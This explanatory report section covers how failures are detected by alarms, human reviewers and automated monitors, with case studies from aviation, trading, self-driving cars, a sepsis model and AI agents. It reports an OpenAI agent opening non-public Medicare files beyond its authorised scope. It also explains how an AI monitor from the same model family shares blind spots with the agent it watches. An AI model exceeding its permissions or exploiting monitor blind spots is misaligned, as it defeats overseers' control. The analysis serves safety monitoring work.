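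The best alarm threshold also depends on the person. Designers usually choose the threshold that would be best if the alarm worked alone, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this is not the best threshold for the alarm and person together. Suppose an alarm with a d′ of 2 examines 10,000 cases a day, 100 of which are failures. A reviewer checks only the cases it flags and recognises 90% of the failures among them. If there are too many flags to check, the reviewer checks a random selection of as many as time allows.

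| Alarm criterion | Flags a day | Failures caught with 200 checks | Failures caught with 2,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| 2.1 | 202 | 39 | 40 |
| 1.0 | 1,655 | 9 | 76 |

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion for the alarm alone is 1.0. When a reviewer can check only 200 flags, that setting catches no more failures than the strictest one. The example assumes the reviewer stays equally careful however many flags are false, but real reviewers may not. *Adjusting Alerting Thresholds* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) describes a smoke alarm that reacts to the faintest smoke. People may learn to ignore it, which could leave them at greater risk than a less sensitive alarm would.

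### Evidence from breast screening

Mammography offers a useful comparison because software and radiologists can examine the same images. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled a tool that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist, who then decides whether to recall the patient. They chose the following figures to be realistic in size but did not measure them on a real tool.

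| Cancers | Share of cancers | Missed by tool | Missed by reader if tool marks it | Missed by reader if tool misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

With these figures, readers miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the tool's misses on easy cancers by 90% lowers the readers' miss rate only to 18.7%, even though nine cancers in ten are easy. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. The tool's mark changes the reader's chance of a miss by only 4 percentage points on easy cancers, compared with 50 on difficult ones. A perfect tool would still leave a miss rate of 16.6% unless the readers also improved. An engineer who wants to help a human monitor should therefore work on the failures that the person misses without help, which may not be the most common ones.

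The model assumes that readers react to the tool the same way after it improves, but they might rely on it more and search less carefully. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, found that readers who used such a tool detected fewer cancers on average than readers in a separate study without one. The difference was greatest for cancers the tool had failed to mark correctly. Comparisons between separate studies can mislead, and Alberdi and colleagues describe automation bias only as a possible explanation.

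A tool's average effect can also hide opposite effects on different users. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, found that a tool helped less skilled readers with relatively easy cancers but hindered the most skilled readers with difficult ones.

More recent software can do the whole task alone. In 2023 Karin Dembrower and colleagues reported a study in which two radiologists and an AI system read the screening images of 55,581 women in Sweden. Between them, they flagged 269 cancers that further tests confirmed. The radiologists flagged 250 of these, including 23 that the AI missed, and the AI flagged 246, including 19 that the radiologists missed. The AI and the radiologists together therefore found 9% more cancers than the AI alone, whereas Anthropic's classifier and the testers together caught 0.6% more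 commands than the classifier alone.

The radiologists were about as good as the AI, while the testers were far worse than the classifier. This probably matters more than any difference in correlation. The Swedish study can't show how much the misses overlapped, because nobody knows how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed.

### Monitors that share the system's blind spots

An automated monitor can also make the same mistakes as the system it watches, which is a particular concern when one language model checks another. In March 2026, Anthropic's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agent. Hiding the agent's explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier, but it can't correct a misjudgement that both models acquired in training.

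*SEAM* (2026) measured this overlap in agents that operate a computer through its screen. The researchers gave models harmful tasks, and separately asked each model to review the same screen and decide whether to stop or proceed. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, one model carried out 95% of the harmful tasks that it approved as a reviewer, and 68% of those that it decided to stop.

A model's average miss rate as a reviewer therefore understates how often it would miss harm in the tasks it carries out itself. As a reviewer, this model would have passed 173 of 450 harmful tasks, or 38%. Of the 354 that it carried out as an agent, it would have passed 165, or 47%. The gap was proportionally larger for a more cautious model, which would have passed 3% of all harmful tasks but 12% of those it carried out. Testing a monitor on a general collection of harmful actions would miss this effect,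 so developers need to test it on the harmful actions that their own agent takes.

Even so, the first model would have stopped 189 of the 354 harmful tasks it carried out. Asking the same model separately whether to stop is thus much better than having no review. A model from another developer may do better, but only if it makes different mistakes. Wang and colleagues list independent judges among the controls that could have addressed most of the failures they studied. These judges would read the evidence that the agents ignored, but Wang and colleagues did not run any.

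Willison prefers to limit what an agent can access, so that safety depends less on detecting bad commands. An agent with no access to a company's customer database can't delete it, even if the classifier and the user both approve the attempt.

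## How failures in deployed systems came to light

Laboratory experiments can count the failures a monitor misses, but they rarely involve real danger, large sums of money or months of routine work. Reports on real failures cover some of these conditions. The failures can be compared by what left the expected range, what the automated checks showed, who noticed and how, and how long it took them to notice.

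### Warnings on Air France 447 and at Knight Capital

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, found that ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

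The flight computers detected the sudden drop in measured speed almost instantly and rejected the readings. But the BEA points out that the messages to the crew reported only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, not the cause. One co-pilot still said within 11 seconds that they had lost the speeds. Neither co-pilot connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and slowed. A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but nobody in the cockpit mentioned it. BEA suggests several possible reasons: another alarm was sounding, the pilot may have believed he was flying too fast, and a guidance display showed commands to keep the nose up. The stall warning had also sounded briefly twice when the speed readings failed. In that flight mode,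 moderate turbulence at cruising altitude can easily trigger it briefly, and crews in earlier incidents had tended to dismiss it as false.

The stall warning then became misleading. It cut out when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the software no longer treated the angle readings as valid. When the pilot pushed the nose down, which was the right response, the software accepted the readings again and the warning restarted. At least twice he reacted by pulling the nose up, which silenced it. No one had said that the aircraft was stalling by the time the recording ended, 4 minutes 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Searchers didn't find the wreckage until April 2011, so investigators waited almost two years for the flight recorders.

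At Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, warnings came before any harm. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to a software update. A technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to market, but not to the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, and on the eighth server the switch still activated it. Power Peg had been built to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares traded and did not retest Power Peg.

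From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August 2012, an internal system at Knight Capital sent 97 emails to a group of staff. The emails referred to the order router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't review them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. One of the router's eight servers then turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it owed, and lost more than $460 million.

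Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but they spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the orders continued. The screen they were using raised no alerts, didn't show the limits for each account, and lagged when trading was heavy. One attempted repair made matters worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which left the faulty old code running there too.

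The account in which the positions accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected the limit to the orders. At a steady rate, the positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within about a second. The stop would have required no information about Power Peg. The SEC also notes that a simple check of the update by a second person could have prevented the failure.

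### Suppressed braking in Tempe

Knight's staff had 45 minutes to act, but the operator of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, had less than six seconds. On the night of 18 March 2018, the vehicle was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road ahead. It hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the vehicle's software had recorded.

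The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before briefly settling on a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object, either standing still or moving along the next lane.

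The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, but an engineer could have used its records to build a warning for objects ahead whose classification kept changing. The recorded speeds imply that the car could have stopped in time, within its own braking limits, if it had started braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. By then it had been tracking the woman it hit for more than three seconds. A rule that slowed the car whenever the system couldn't classify an object ahead consistently might have prevented the collision, but it would also have slowed the car for many harmless objects.

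Because of concern about false alarms, Uber had designed the software to suppress braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and gave the operator no alert during the one-second delay. When the delay ended, it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to plan a gradual slowdown. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving.

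The operator had been looking down for most of the six seconds before impact, and records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for inadequate safeguards against operator complacency. The company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely reviewed the video of them.

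About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system had warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds, which showed that she could respond when prompted. If the system had alerted her when the radar first detected something, and she had responded as quickly, she would have had 2.6 seconds left, which was enough to stop. But the radar also detects every ordinary car, so alerting her to each new object would have produced constant false alarms.

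### A hospital's check of a sepsis model

A poor prediction about a patient can be harder to notice than a collision, because the patient may have become ill anyway and doctors may already have started treatment. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

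| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not already received timely antibiotics, so doctors learned something useful from its alerts about 7% of patients with sepsis.

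Much of the gap between the two sets of figures arose because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the hospital's researchers used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considers billing codes too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The case is therefore only partly one of distribution shift, and the model may have been equally poor at predicting clinical sepsis in the hospitals where Epic developed it.

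Nurses had earlier reported a different problem, too many alerts. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan responded by pausing the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. A change in the mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. Nurses could see the alerts themselves, but finding the cases the model missed took a comparison with patient records, because a missed case produces no alert.

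The hospital stays in that comparison ended in October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The results appeared 20 months later, about three years after the model's release. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

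The same researchers tested Epic's second version, which each hospital had adjusted with its own data, at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the independent results broadly supported the developer's. But the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be badly wrong. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as misses lowers the share of cases caught there from 60% to 42%.

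### School buses and a Medicare portal

Waymo's difficulties with school buses also came to light through records made outside the company. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo taxi passing a bus that was displaying these signals, and the federal road safety regulator opened an investigation the next month. In Austin, Texas, the school district already had cameras on its buses to catch drivers who break this law. By late November it had counted 19 cases involving Waymo vehicles since the school year began in August.

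School buses drive on ordinary streets every school day, and the law is the same at each stop, so Waymo could not have left them out of its operating domain. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might therefore not have flagged them. The district's cameras needed no such detector because they recorded whether a vehicle passed while the stop arm was out. The vehicle's task is much harder and includes determining whether it is safe and legal to move off.

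The cameras also made it possible to check Waymo's repair. According to the district, five of the 19 cases happened after Waymo said it had updated its software. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December for a further correction. A company that checked a fix only with its own tests could easily have missed those five cases. In cities whose buses don't carry cameras, Waymo had no such check and depended on its own data or on somebody filming at the right moment.

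In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, one to three months later. The agent had breached its authorised scope, meaning that it did something nobody had given it permission to do. This was not a statistical shift, and the input was probably not unusual. A web page and its files can look familiar to a model whether or not it has permission to open them, so a drift monitor could show nothing wrong. Detecting such a breach requires a record of what the agent may access and a check of each action against it. A site's owner can also look for unexpected visits in its logs, but may not know whose agent made them.

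### Requests for help in a power cut

In one of these cases, the automated system itself detected that conditions were difficult. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its vehicles to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The company later said its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit lights that day. However, so many requests arrived together that some vehicles waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

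The vehicles detected the change at once and took the cautious option, but too few people were available to answer their confirmation requests. Waymo said it had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was smaller, and that it would revise them.

### The cases compared

| Case | What left the expected range | What automated checks showed | Who noticed, and how | How long it took |
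|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 (2009) | Airspeed readings, then the aircraft's angle to the air | Computers rejected the readings; a stall warning sounded | A co-pilot saw that the speeds had gone; nobody mentioned the stall | 11 seconds for the speeds; over 4 minutes without naming the stall |
| Knight Capital (2012) | Old code running on one server | 97 emails; a screen of positions without alerts | Senior staff saw the positions | At the market's opening, then 45 minutes to stop the orders |
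| Uber, Tempe (2018) | A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | Changing classifications; an alert 0.2 seconds before impact | The operator looked up | About 1 second before impact, 4.6 seconds after first detection |
| Epic sepsis model (2018–21) | Patients and a definition of sepsis unlike the developer's | Many alerts, but no measure of missed cases | Nurses felt the load; hospital researchers checked the records | About three years from release to publication |
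| Waymo, school buses (2025) | Driving at stopped buses | Cameras on the buses recorded violations | The school district reviewed the recordings | 19 cases in about three months |
| Waymo, power cut (2025) | Unlit traffic lights across a city | Vehicles asked for confirmation | The vehicles' own software | At once, but some answers came late |
| OpenAI agent (2026) | Access beyond what anyone had authorised | Nothing that alerted OpenAI at the time | OpenAI learned of it in August | One to three months |

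Watching the system was part of the job for the Air France crew, Knight's staff and the Uber operator. Of the three, only the Uber operator clearly wasn't watching. The Air France crew and Knight's staff quickly noticed that something was wrong but didn't find the cause in time. A message that named the fault, or a control that stopped the system while they investigated, would have helped them more than a better detector.

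The University of Michigan researchers and the Austin school district were outside the companies that built the systems, and nobody had appointed them to monitor those systems. But they had independent sources of correct answers, which Epic and Waymo lacked or were not using. The researchers had patient records, and the district had pictures of its own stop arms. Nurses were different because they suffered the consequences of the model's alerts without having set out to check it.

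Failures took longest to discover when a single one did no obvious damage. This is partly true by definition, since people notice a crash right away. The pattern still matters when deciding where to focus effort, because an organisation can't rely on complaints about a sepsis case that nobody knew the model had missed. Seven chosen cases are not enough to estimate how often outsiders find failures before assigned monitors do.

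### Catches that leave little record

Public records overrepresent the failures that monitors did not catch in time. A failure that kills people or loses $460 million leads to an official investigation. If a monitor catches the same failure early, there may be nothing to investigate, and the company has little reason to publish an account of the near miss.

In a hypothetical example, software monitors face 900 failures and catch 95% of them, while people face 100 failures and catch half. The software misses 45 and the people miss 50. An analyst who counted public disasters would conclude that the two were about equally reliable, although the people's miss rate was ten times as high. More disaster reports would not correct this error, because they include only the failures that were missed.

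Before Air France 447 crashed in 2009, other crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice and landed safely. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities knew about these incidents but considered the risk under control, because a procedure existed and the known flights had not strayed far from their paths. Only later analysis showed that crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure. According to the BEA, crews' reports were often too imprecise to reveal this, and investigators had no cockpit recording for many of the incidents.

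Investigations also make warnings look clearer than they were. Knight's 97 emails stand out because we now know what they meant. To judge whether staff should have spotted them, an investigator would need to know how many similar emails arrived on days when nothing was wrong. Likewise, the Uber fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and no one can tell from the crash alone how often operators on those trips took over in time.

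Some failures that people catch in time do become public. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have started with far more than five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably triggered the alarm. The story became widely known only in the 1990s, which suggests that such cases can easily stay hidden.

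Petrov used knowledge that was not in the satellites' software. An attack was also unlikely to begin with. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. Even if the system never missed an attack, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. But Petrov had no proof at the time that the alarm was false, and he later put his confidence at about 50%. The Air France pilots may have doubted their stall warning for similar reasons, and that warning was correct. One famous case of a person rightly disbelieving an alarm is therefore weak evidence that people are good at judging which alarms are false.

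Software detected and partly contained the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell sharply within minutes. Automated traders were rapidly reselling contracts on the S&P 500 share index to one another as the price dropped. A system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, designed to detect trades that would move the price too far, paused trading in the main contract for five seconds. American regulators reported that selling pressure eased and buyers returned during the pause, and that the price soon began to recover. No person could have assessed the market and paused trading in time. However, many individual shares, which traded elsewhere, continued to fall, and some briefly sold for a cent.

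The exchange's software had a narrower task than Petrov's. It only had to check whether the next trades would cross a limit, not determine why prices were falling or whether they should, and a mistaken pause would have delayed trading by five seconds. Two years later, Knight had a similar limit but had not connected it to anything.
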